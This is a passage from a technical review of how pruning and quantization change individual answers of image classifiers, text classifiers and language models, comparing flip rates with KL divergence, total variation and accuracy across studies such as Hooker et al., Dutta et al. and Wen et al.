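The probability of the first token is $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and a small shift changes it by about $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))|\Delta|$. Averaging this over all positions gives a total variation of

$$\rho\,\mathrm{mean}|\Delta|\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))\,dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathrm{mean}|\Delta|,$$

the same as the flip rate. In real text, small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and other tokens also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. In Felicio's data these two effects mostly cancelled.

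If pruning shifts the model's outputs by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the margins and the number of flips change in proportion to $\varepsilon$. KL divergence grows with $\varepsilon^2$ instead, because it is at its minimum when the two distributions are equal. Flips should therefore grow with the square root of KL, and they roughly did. The fitted exponent averaged between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the text, though flips grew faster than that above a KL of about 0.25. This means an improvement reduces KL by a larger percentage than it reduces flips. Felicio tested versions of Google's Gemma 3 models that had been through extra training to withstand quantization. Their KL was 29–57% of what ordinary quantization caused, while their flip rate was 55–77% of the ordinary rate.

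The square-root rule can't turn a reported KL into a flip rate without a further number, which varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text. KL can therefore rank two models wrongly. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller distance:

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
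|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Within one experiment, KL is a safe way to rank methods by how many answers they change, but comparing KL figures from different reports can be misleading.

Results on code were harder to predict. Before generating a new test set of Python programs, Felicio registered five predictions, then checked them on eight of the models. The predictions about square-root growth and the ratio of flips to total variation held for all eight, with ratios from 0.98 to 1.05. The other three, all about KL, failed for at least half of the models. One of these, that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common curve relating KL to flips, failed for all eight. Felicio concedes that this criterion was too strict, since only 38% of the earlier results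 would have met it, but the errors on code were about three times as large as before. Models pruned by SparseGPT and Wanda flipped a median of 21% and 12% more tokens, respectively, than the curve predicted, so KL on code tended to understate how much these methods had changed the models.

Total variation also failed on code in a second registered test, which used three new models. The median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. For anyone who can run both the original and pruned models, counting the flips is better, since it takes no more computation than measuring a distance.

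### The mean of a distance is still an average

Felicio traces most of KL's unreliability to averaging. Two texts of 100 tokens can both have a mean KL of 0.01, even if every token in the first has a KL of 0.01, while a single token in the second has a KL of 1 and the rest have 0. In the first text, every token with a small enough margin might flip, whereas in the second at most one can. School mathematics resembles the second text, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain and most of the change occurs in a few.

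Large changes on single cases matter most to someone looking for rare failures, and the mean hides them as thoroughly as accuracy does. Suppose two pruned models each answer 10,000 questions. Model A has a KL of 0.003 on every question. Model B has a KL of 0.001 on all but five questions and a KL of 4 on those five, so both models have a mean KL of about 0.003. A KL of 4 is about what results when the original model gives an answer 99% probability and the pruned model gives it less than 2%.

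| | Mean | Median | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Model B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4 |

Model B looks better even at the 99.9th percentile, because the ten largest values don't affect that percentile. Upper percentiles are still useful because they show changes that affect one case in a hundred or a thousand, and they don't depend on a single case as the maximum does. But the report should also include the maximum, and someone should read the cases with the largest changes, because a large KL could come from a switch between two spellings of the same word or from a drug dose that is now ten times too high. Numerical noise can also produce some differences, even between two runs of the unchanged model.

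With language models, the choice of what to take percentiles over also matters. Dutta and colleagues, for example, average KL over the tokens of each answer option, then over the options, and then over the questions. Averaging over tokens can hide a large change on a single token. A KL of 4 on one token in a 500-token answer averages out to 0.008 if the other tokens haven't changed. Taking the largest KL within each answer, and then percentiles of those values over answers, avoids this dilution.

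### Long answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a pruned model writes on its own, one changed token can therefore alter everything after it. Felicio's measurements don't capture this effect, because both models read a fixed text. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, only $0.99^{200}\approx 13\%$ of 200-token answers would stay the same. Felicio found that disagreements cluster, so the real share would probably be higher.

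*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for models that always choose the most likely token. The original model generates an answer. The tester then runs the pruned model on this answer and checks at each position whether its most likely token matches the token in the answer. One measure is the number of tokens before the first mismatch, and the other is the total number of mismatches. Both require a single pass through the pruned model.

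Perplexity on an ordinary reference text can miss such changes. Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two sets of model outputs can have almost the same perplexity and still lead to a different token at every position. They also compared pruning the smallest weights of a Llama 2 model with pruning weights at random. The position of the first mismatched token distinguished the two methods, while perplexity did so no better than guessing.

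Loss is more informative when measured on the original model's own answers. Wherever the pruned model prefers a different token, it gives the original model's token a probability of at most one half, which adds at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the summed loss. If the average loss over a 100-token answer is 0.05, the sum is 5, so the pruned model can prefer a different token at no more than seven positions. A high loss doesn't imply many such differences, because the pruned model can be unsure at every position and still prefer the same tokens.

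The total number of mismatches doesn't show what the pruned model would have written by itself, because the test returns it to the original model's text after every mismatch. The first mismatch shows where the two answers would diverge, but not whether the difference matters. The pruned model might use a synonym and reach the same conclusion, or it might change a number and get everything after it wrong. To find out, one has to let both models finish and compare the part that matters, such as the final number, whether a program passes its tests, or whether the model refused the request. Dutta and colleagues do this for mathematics problems by counting how often the final answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

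### Weighting flips by the harm they do

The number of flips is a poor guide to their effect on accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by magnitude and with Wanda, then compared versions that had the same KL of 0.10 on school mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) explain such differences by separating the number of correctness flips, $m=b+c$, from the share $f$ of them that are beneficial. The net change in accuracy is then $m(2f-1)/n$. KL mainly reflects $m$, while the sign of the change depends on $f$. They tested only quantized models. Among 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B, those with lower mean KL tended to have better average benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72), but among the 17 versions closest to the original,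 the correlation was 0.00. Using the 99th percentile of KL instead of the mean gave −0.11, so upper percentiles, though useful for finding large changes, are not useful for ranking good models by quality.

The result for the 17 versions partly follows from how Nikolić and colleagues chose the group, because they set its boundary where the correlation stopped being significant. Their test on individual programming problems doesn't have that weakness. For each problem that exactly one of two quantized models solved, they checked whether the model with the lower KL on that problem was the one that solved it. It was only 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The first author works at ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models, and every pair included one of its models.

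Measuring harm therefore requires a judgment about what each mistake costs. Let $C(y,k)$ be the cost of answering $k$ when the correct answer is $y$. The average added harm is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; C(y_i,v_i)-C(y_i,u_i)\bigr).$$

Counting only increases in harm prevents improvements on some cases from cancelling harm on others. If every wrong answer has a harm score of 1 and every right answer has a score of 0, this measure is the harmful flip rate. With other scores, it also counts changes from one wrong answer to a worse one. Suppose a model sorts patients, and for someone who needs an ambulance, "see a doctor today" scores 10 and "wait a week" scores 100. If pruning changes the first answer to the second, that adds 90, although both answers are wrong. Sending a patient with a cold to a doctor today might score 1, so ninety new mistakes of that kind would add as much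 harm as that one change.

Testers should decide how much each error counts before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose values that make the pruned model pass. A rare but disastrous error can also have little effect on the weighted average, so testers should also report the largest increase on any single case.

Weighting by the original model's confidence is easier, because nobody has to judge how harmful each error would be. Chen and colleagues do this with a measure called stability, the weighted share of questions whose correctness stays the same. Each question's weight is $e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the spread in perplexity between its answer options, so a flip on a question that the original model answered confidently is meant to count for more. But the average spreads they report for Race-H are only about 0.001, so the weights are almost exactly 1 and the result is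 nearly the same as an unweighted count. Confidence also doesn't measure harm, since a model can be nearly undecided about a question as serious as whether a patient needs an ambulance.

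## Which cases change in pruned image and text classifiers

When pruning leaves a classifier's average accuracy unchanged, the cases it classifies differently may still have something in common. Hooker and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to look for such a pattern, in a study released in 2019 and revised in 2021. They used three image collections. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the networks had to classify as blond or not blond. For each collection, they trained 30 networks from different random starting weights at each level of pruning, and another 30 without pruning.

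The study removed weights by magnitude during training, so its pruned networks were trained separately from the unpruned ones, not cut down from them. It compares the typical answers of the pruned group with those of the unpruned group.

They first compared the groups class by class. For each network, they subtracted its overall accuracy from its accuracy on one class, which gave 30 differences for the pruned group and 30 for the unpruned group. If overall accuracy falls by 1 point and accuracy on canoes falls by 10, the difference for canoes falls by 9 points. They then used Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two groups have different means, to calculate the probability that a gap between the groups at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance. They counted the class as affected if that probability was 5% or less.

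They also compared the groups image by image. Let $m_0(x)$ be the label that the unpruned networks most often give to image $x$, and let $m_t(x)$ be the most common label among the networks with a share $t$ of their weights pruned. The image is a "pruning identified exemplar" if

$$m_0(x) \neq m_t(x).$$

This is an answer flip between two majority votes. Unlike the comparison of classes, it involves no test of significance.

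The paper contains two tables of the ImageNet results, which disagree about the number of affected classes:

| Networks | Accuracy | Affected classes (main text) | Affected classes (appendix) | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 69 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 145 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 317 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 582 | 637 | 5,136 |
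| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 53 | 58 | 2,019 |

The test set has 50,000 images, so the exemplars make up 4.4% of it at 50% pruning and 10.3% at 90%. Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the mean loss was much larger than the mean gain. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves overall accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on a small subset of classes. This fits the lower levels of pruning better than the highest, where more than half of the classes were affected.

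### How much comes from training the networks again

Rounding a network's weights from 32 bits to 16 barely changes its calculations, and accuracy hardly changed. Yet the rounded networks' most common label differed from that of the unpruned networks on 2,019 images, more than at 30% pruning. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate group of 30 networks for each compression method, so the most likely explanation is that any two groups of 30 separately trained networks disagree on about 2,000 ImageNet images, even without compression. Comparing two unpruned groups would have settled this, but neither the main text nor the appendix includes that comparison.

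Majority votes remove most, but not all, of the randomness of training. Suppose a newly trained network classifies a certain picture as a paddle with probability 0.7 and as a canoe with probability 0.3. Two such networks will disagree 42% of the time, but the majorities of two groups of 30 will disagree only about 2% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the majorities will still disagree nearly a quarter of the time. A few thousand pictures with probabilities this close would be enough to produce a count like the one for 16-bit rounding.

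If 2,019 is roughly the number to expect without pruning, the effect on single images looks quite different at each level:

- **30% pruned:** nothing is left, since the count is 200 lower than for rounding.
- **50% pruned:** 174 images are left, or 0.3% of the test set. Since the count at 30% was 200 below the one for rounding, an excess of 174 could easily be noise too.
- **70% pruned:** 1,054 images are left, about 2%.
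- **90% pruned:** 3,117 images are left, about 6%.

These subtractions are rough, because pruning can flip some of the same images that a new training run would have flipped. But they suggest that the clearest changes to single images came at pruning levels where accuracy also fell, by 1.7 points at 70% and 4.1 points at 90%. At 50% pruning, where average accuracy held up best, the image counts are weak evidence of damage that the average doesn't show.

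The CelebA results support a similar reading. Networks quantized to 8 bits produced 404 or 414 exemplars, depending on the method, out of roughly 20,000 test photographs. At 30% and 50% pruning, the counts were 555 and 638, modestly higher than with quantization, although accuracy was slightly higher than without pruning. At 90% pruning, the count was 3,229, but accuracy had fallen by only 0.66 points. This is the study's best example of many single cases changing while average accuracy changes little.

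The class results are more reliable. With 1,000 classes, a 5% threshold would mark about 50 even if pruning had no effect. The test marked close to that number for the 16-bit networks (53 or 58) and only slightly more at 30% pruning (68 or 69). But chance can account for at most about a third of the marked classes at 50% pruning, and less than a tenth at 90%. On CIFAR-10, the test marked no more than two of the ten classes at any level.

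A statistically significant change can be small. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so each image accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy. Suppose accuracy on a class varies between training runs with a standard deviation of three points. With 30 networks in each group, the test would detect a shift of about 1.5 points, which is less than one image. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of affected classes whether a particular class has become unusable.

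The same table also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that quantization does far less uneven harm than pruning. One 8-bit method had the same accuracy as 30% pruning, 76.46%, but affected 113 or 119 classes, compared with 68 or 69 for pruning. Much of quantization's apparent advantage may come from comparing it with heavier pruning.

### Hard, ambiguous and mislabelled images

The exemplars are difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified 76.75% of all ImageNet images correctly but only 28.74% of the exemplars found at 50% pruning. Selecting images on which two groups of networks disagree tends to pick images with small decision margins, whatever caused the disagreement, so this low accuracy alone is not evidence that pruning harms hard cases in particular.

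Unpruned networks were right on 26% of the exemplars found at 10% and 30% pruning, 32% of those found at 70%, and 40% of those found at 90%. Heavier pruning apparently adds pictures that the unpruned networks handled better. If about 2,000 of the exemplars at 90% were as hard for the unpruned networks as those at 30%, these networks would have got about half of the others right. Those others would still be harder than average, but many would be pictures that an unpruned network could usually classify correctly.

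Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet pictures, about half of them exemplars, without telling them which were which. The volunteers found several objects in 59% of the exemplars and 40% of the other pictures. Cartoons, paintings and other abstract depictions made up 5.8% of the exemplars and 3.4% of the others. Blur, overlaid text and similar defects appeared in 13.7% of the exemplars and 14.4% of the others, although the paper lists corrupted images among the types that are more common in exemplars.

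The study also found more incorrect or inadequate labels among the exemplars, and more pictures from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs. The paper gives the same percentages for both traits, 43.55% for exemplars and 8.90% for the rest, so at least one pair is probably a copying error and the size of either difference is uncertain.

A changed answer on some of these pictures does no harm. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, and ImageNet's label is "paddle", a change from "paddle" to "canoe" counts as a harmful flip although both answers are true. If the label is wrong, a flip that counts as harmful may be a correction. But confusing two species of crab is a real mistake, however similar they look. Someone has to look at the flipped pictures to separate these cases, which is feasible when there are 2,193 of them instead of 50,000. Hooker and colleagues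 suggest using exemplars in this way to find data that needs cleaning. They also wonder whether very large networks use some of their weights on a problem that better data would solve.

CelebA has only two possible answers, blond or not blond, so when the majority of pruned networks disagrees with the majority of unpruned networks, one of them must match the label. Unpruned networks were right on 49.37% of a sample of CelebA exemplars, so the pruned networks were probably right about as often. That would mean the harmful and beneficial flips nearly cancelled.

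### Text classifiers

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, carried out the same kind of experiment on text. They used two networks. BERT has about 109 million weights and had already learned from a large body of text before they trained it for each task. The BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text in both directions, has about 650,000 weights, and they trained it from scratch. The four tasks were:

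- judging whether a film review is positive or negative;
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither;
- assigning news reports to any of 23 topics;
- assigning abstracts of computer science papers to any of 54 subjects.

The researchers combined eight pruning methods with five pruning levels and trained 30 networks for each combination, 9,600 pruned networks in all, plus 240 unpruned ones. Each level is a percentage of the weights that the methods were allowed to remove. Pruning BERT "by 50%" removed 39% of its weights because its large table of word representations was exempt.

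The table gives the percentage of test texts on which the majority answer of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned networks. It covers the pruning method that preserved average scores best overall. This method scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient (the slope of the loss as that weight varies), added up over 100 training texts. It removes the lowest-scoring weights in three rounds, with more training after each.

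| Network and texts | 20% pruned | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 4 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| BERT, news | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 32 |
| BERT, abstracts | 29 | 37 | 45 | 51 | 63 |
| BiLSTM, film reviews | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| BiLSTM, sentence pairs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| BiLSTM, news | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| BiLSTM, abstracts | 41 | 40 | 37 | 28 | 59 |

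The figures for abstracts are high partly because an abstract can belong to several subjects, and it counts as changed if the majorities disagree about any of the 54. If each subject had an independent 0.6% chance of changing, 28% of the abstracts would change.

Tropeano and colleagues report that the share of changed texts rises with pruning, with very few exceptions, but in the rows above this mostly holds for BERT and not for the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's shares are nearly flat up to 90% pruning, and its share for abstracts falls from 41% to 28%. The changes in abstracts become rarer as pruning removes more weights, so pruning can hardly be their main cause.

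The extra training is a more likely cause. Three of the eight methods keep training the network after each round of pruning, so its weights get four times as much training as those of an unpruned network. At 20% pruning, these three methods changed 39–41% of the BiLSTM's answers on abstracts, even when they chose the weights to remove at random. The other five methods, which prune before training or reset the remaining weights after each round, changed 21–26%. The same split appeared on film reviews, where the first three methods changed 5% of answers and the rest changed 2%.

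Like the image study, this one had no second group of unpruned networks to directly measure random differences between training runs. But two of the methods changed only 3% of BERT's answers on sentence pairs at 20% pruning, so those differences can't account for much more than that. Of the 13% of answers that changed at 90% pruning, about 10 points must have another cause, most likely the pruning itself. Some harsher methods broke the network. After several of them pruned BERT by 99%, its answers changed on 66% of sentence pairs, which is about what one would expect if it gave every pair the same answer.

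Tropeano and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much further on the changed texts than on the whole test set, and they conclude that pruning does most of its damage on these texts. Much of that gap results from how they selected the texts. If two majorities agree on 95% of the cases, any difference in their accuracy must come from the other 5%, so a drop of 1 point overall is a drop of 20 points on the changed cases. This would be true even if the changed texts were an ordinary sample of the test set.

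The texts whose classification changes are harder to characterize. For BERT on sentence pairs, these texts were up to 3% harder to read than average by standard readability formulas, contained up to 6% more difficult words, and were up to 2% longer. The pairs average 23 tokens, so 2% is about half a token. These differences are weak support for the warning that pruned models may do worse on long medical or legal documents.

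A stronger pattern appeared in the training data. Tropeano and colleagues scored each training text by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over the 30 networks early in training. In the groups with the highest scores, the answer changed for up to 80–100% of the texts with BERT and up to 70% with the BiLSTM. The score measures error, although the study describes the highest-scoring texts as those with the largest influence on how well a network generalises. With two possible answers, the score is 0 when the network is certain and right, 0.71 when it is undecided and 1.41 when it is certain and wrong. Much of the pattern is therefore another sign that answers to difficult texts are the most likely to change.

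### Why some groups lose more

Predicting which groups will be worse off after pruning requires defining the groups before seeing which answers change. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, using UTKFace, a collection of face photographs that a network had to sort into five ethnic categories. White faces made up 42% of the photographs, and a mixed category called "Others" made up 7%. As magnitude pruning removed more weights, accuracy on White faces stayed steady, then rose at high levels of pruning. Accuracy on "Others" started much lower and fell sharply.

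Their explanation starts from the loss that pruning adds for a group $a$. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\bar\theta$ for the pruned ones, and $J(\theta; D_a)$ for the average loss over the group's data, this added loss is

$$R(a) = J(\bar\theta; D_a) - J(\theta; D_a).$$

Let $\Delta = \bar\theta - \theta$ be the change in the weights. Apart from terms that are negligible when $\Delta$ is small,

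$$R(a) \le \|g_a\| \cdot \|\Delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a \|\Delta\|^2.$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss, and $\lambda_a$ is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. The change in the weights is the same for every group, so only the gradient and curvature can differ between groups.

Small groups tend to have large gradients because training minimises the average over all the data. Where training ends, the gradient of that average is zero. With two groups that make up shares $w_a$ and $w_b$ of the data, this means

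$$w_a g_a + w_b g_b = 0.$$

If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as large as the other's and points in the opposite direction. A deletion that lowers the large group's loss by 0.01 then raises the small group's by about 0.09, leaving the average unchanged. The saliency of Le Cun and colleagues allows the same cancellation between single cases.

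The equation doesn't determine which group gains. A different deletion could lower the small group's loss by 0.09 and raise the large group's by 0.01, so the gradient predicts the size of a group's change better than its direction. With three or more groups, the link between a group's size and its gradient is also looser, because the gradients of two large groups can cancel out, leaving a small group with a gradient of zero. In the UTKFace experiment, however, smaller groups tended to have larger gradients, as did groups on which the network was less accurate.

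The curvature depends on how close a group's cases lie to the decision boundary, where the network is undecided. For a classifier with two answers, let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to one of them and $y$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Tran and colleagues prove that $\lambda_a$ is at most the group's average of

$$p(1-p)\,\|\nabla p\|^2 + |p-y|\,\lambda(\nabla^2 p),$$

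where $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the network's output and $\lambda(\nabla^2 p)$ is the output's own greatest curvature. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The second term grows with the size of the error. A group whose cases the network finds difficult can therefore lose more even if it is not small.

Both results are upper limits, so they allow a larger loss for some groups but don't prove that it will occur. The evidence for the explanation therefore has to come from the experiment, where the categories differ in more than size. "Others" is a mixed category and may be hard to recognise for that reason alone. The network's task was also to name the same category that defines the group. If pruning made it answer "White" more often when unsure, accuracy would rise on White faces and fall on the rest, as Tran and colleagues observed.

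Other studies have found similar inequalities. Hooker and colleagues found that some groups defined by gender and age were overrepresented among the exemplars in a hair-colour recognition task on CelebA. Good and colleagues, whose work Tran and colleagues cite as concurrent with their own, found that pruning widened the gaps in accuracy between classes, and they proposed an algorithm to reduce the effect. According to Tropeano and colleagues, a 2023 study of medical image classifiers by Holste and colleagues reported that pruning can do more harm to rare classes.

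However, in the two text collections with many labels, Tropeano and colleagues found changed texts in both common and rare classes, roughly in proportion to class size, so rarity does not fully explain which texts change. Only the most common class had fewer changed texts than its size would predict, most noticeably among the news reports.

Tran and colleagues report that they largely removed the inequality by adding terms to the training loss that penalise differences between groups in gradient size and in distance from the decision boundary. These terms require a group label for every training example, so they can't protect a group that nobody recorded. Blakeney and colleagues instead studied distillation as a way to reduce bias in pruned networks, but Hosseini and colleagues found that distillation can itself produce unfair models.

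## How much language models change when their scores hold

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues counted flips in compressed language models. They tested chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 billion to 70 billion weights, mostly after quantization to 8 or 4 bits. In their main comparison, six quantized versions answered seven sets of questions. Accuracy differed from the original's by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one version had almost no flips. It stored the weights at 8 bits with the GPTQ method and kept the rest of the calculation at 16 bits.

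Answers to harder questions flipped more often. With one 4-bit method, the flip rate was 8–16% on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, the rate was 12–30% for two of the quantization methods. On trivia questions, which the models answered correctly about 80% of the time, it was 2–4%. Larger models usually had lower flip rates.

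Dutta and colleagues also tested pruning, on fewer models and tasks. They deleted layers from the end of Llama2-13B, following Gromov and colleagues, and separately pruned it with Wanda. In both experiments, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first while the flip rate rose steadily. With layer deletion, the flip rate rose almost linearly, so the model's answers were changing before the accuracy collapse that Gromov and colleagues had found.

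### Longer answers from quantized models

A flipped multiple-choice answer may not matter to someone who uses a model to write, so Dutta and colleagues also gave the quantized models MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up, and had GPT-4 score the answers out of ten. The original Llama2-70B scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The five quantized versions of Yi-34B that they tested scored 0.05 to 0.33 below the original. They didn't give MT-Bench to pruned models.

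Many of these drops are no larger than the likely noise. The 8-bit GPTQ method caused almost no flips, yet its version of Llama2-70B still scored 0.21 lower than the original. Two quantized versions of Llama2-13B scored about 0.3 higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in GPT-4's scoring. The six comparisons for Llama2-70B also use the same score for the original, so if that score was too high by chance, all six versions would look worse by comparison.

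Dutta and colleagues also read the answers of Llama2-70B and two of its quantized versions, whose MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's. One question asked what happens to the radius and period of a satellite's circular orbit if its speed decreases. The original correctly answered that both increase. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions both answered that the radius decreases, and justified this with incorrect physics. When another prompt asked for only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version listed one from 1954.

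They describe ten such questions, out of about 30 where they noticed similar problems. They call this reading subjective and possibly unrepresentative. They picked the examples for their faults, so the examples show what can go wrong in a model with a steady MMLU score, but not how often.

### What the public records show

Singh looked for flips in question-by-question results that other people had published. The survey covers 1,707 comparisons between an original language model and a quantized version of it, each on one test or one part of a test. The models have 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. Because the survey covers only quantization, it is evidence about how well average scores reveal changed answers, but not about how many answers pruning changes.

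The median flip rate, counting changes in correctness, was 12.0%, and the median absolute change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The median flip rate was therefore 5.4 times the median accuracy change, but when the ratio was calculated separately for each comparison where accuracy changed, its median was 3.85.

The records come from two sources:

| Source | Comparisons | Median flip rate | Median net change |
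|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' quantized versions of 2023 models, from a public leaderboard | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 models quantized and tested by Neural Magic and Red Hat | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |

The newer versions flipped about a third as many answers, and their net changes were smaller by almost the same factor. In both groups, the typical flip rate was about five times the typical net change.

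The original and quantized models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of the comparisons. In 128 of those, some answers still flipped between correct and incorrect. The median flip rate over all 145 was 7.2%.

The most extreme of these cases is a GPTQ version of a model with 7 billion weights, tested on the 198 questions of one MMLU subject. Quantization made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct, each 17.17% of the total. Accuracy therefore didn't change, although correctness flipped on more than a third of the questions. If each of the 68 flips were equally likely to go in either direction, they would split evenly about one time in ten, so the exact tie is not very surprising. Such ties are more common on short tests, and Singh warns against treating the case as typical.

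Singh's results seem to contradict the finding that harder tests produce more flips. The median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU but only 4.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which the original models were less accurate. Singh concludes that a test's difficulty doesn't determine how many answers flip. But the old leaderboard didn't include GPQA, so the GPQA results must come from the newer Llama models, which flipped less in general, while most of the MMLU results probably come from the leaderboard. The two sets of results therefore differ in quantization quality as well as test difficulty, so comparing them can't settle the disagreement.

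The survey is also limited by its sources. A leaderboard comparison exists only if someone chose to submit both the original and quantized models, and the company records come from firms testing their own products. Many of the tests are short. Singh had to leave out some pairs because the leaderboard had scored the two models on different questions, a mismatch that could not be detected from the average scores. The medians therefore describe the published evidence and may not reflect how a typical quantized model behaves.

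Rababah and colleagues found an even more extreme example when they quantized four language models to between 8 and 2 bits and counted the questions that both the original and the quantized version answered correctly. On WinoGrande, where the model has to choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to, Vicuna-7B was 52% accurate both before and after quantization to 6 bits, but both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions. Each version was right on another 22.6% that the other got wrong, so the flip rate was 45.2%.

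Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this test, and two unrelated models with 52% accuracy would both be right on about 27% of the questions. The original model could hardly do the task, so it had little skill for quantization to preserve or damage.

Something besides quantization also seems to have changed between the runs. On ARC, a set of school science questions, going to 8 bits lowered accuracy by 10 to 17 points for three of the models and raised it by about 10 points for Vicuna, but going from 8 bits to 4 changed almost nothing. Rounding to 8 bits normally has very little effect, so Rababah and colleagues may have scored the original models under different conditions from the quantized ones. That would inflate the flip rates, and it makes their conclusion that no quantized model behaves identically to its original weaker than it appears.

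### Picking an answer and producing it

Most of these tests are multiple choice. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pruned model that still picks the right answer can also produce it without seeing the options.

The researchers used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages. Each question came with a passage to read. In the open format, the model had to answer in a few words, always using its most likely next token. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave each of four answers, one of them correct, and took the most probable as its choice. They kept only the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats and checked how the pruned model answered them.

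For five of the languages, the table shows how many of these questions the pruned model could still answer from the list but could no longer answer without it.

| Language | Right from the list, wrong without it |
|---|---|
| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

Across all nine languages, the share was about 28%. Few questions failed in both formats. Multiple-choice accuracy over all the questions fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%, so someone who checked only that score would have thought the model was almost intact.

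The percentages in the table count only losses, because the test leaves out every question that the original model got wrong in either format. Some of those answers may have improved. In English, accuracy in the open format fell by 1.1 points, so improvements probably offset most of the 12%. But the two figures must come from different samples, since a drop of 1.1 points isn't possible with 200 questions.

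Wen and colleagues argue that pruning usually lowers the right answer's rank without erasing the answer. For questions that the pruned model could answer only from the list, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the model's predictions, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A token ranked third or fourth is still quite likely, but a model that always takes the most likely token will never choose it. For questions that the original model had already got wrong, the median rank after pruning was 17.

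They also let the models draw ten answers at random according to their probabilities, on 100 questions per language, and checked whether any of the ten was right:

| | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer is right | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten random answers is right | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning lowered the score by 9.1 points in the first row and by only 0.7 in the second. Generating ten answers doesn't repair the pruned model, because a user still has to know which one to believe. The recovery also varied by language. Among questions that the pruned model got wrong, ten random answers included a right one 59% of the time in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, so more of the damage in those two languages may be a real loss.

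The experiment tested reading and answering more than stored knowledge, because the passage was part of the prompt. The pruned model failed to give the expected answer even with the text available. The words "erased" and "demoted" could wrongly suggest that the experiment tested what the model remembers.

Some of the failures are also only failures of form. The scoring program marked an answer as correct if it contained the expected words. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The program counted the second answer as wrong, although 1427 is in the fifteenth century. When Wen and colleagues put one solved example before each question, the gap between the original and the pruned model shrank from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have helped simply by showing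 what kind of answer to give. It helped less in Bengali, where the gap shrank from 10.0 to 7.5 points.

The main result doesn't depend on easy wrong options. The share of questions the model could answer only when it saw the list of options fell only from 27.2% to 26.5% when the wrong options were replaced with ones spelled more like the correct answer. The effect also appeared in two other models, Mistral-7B (38.7%) and Phi-3-mini (49.6%), and with a second set of questions.

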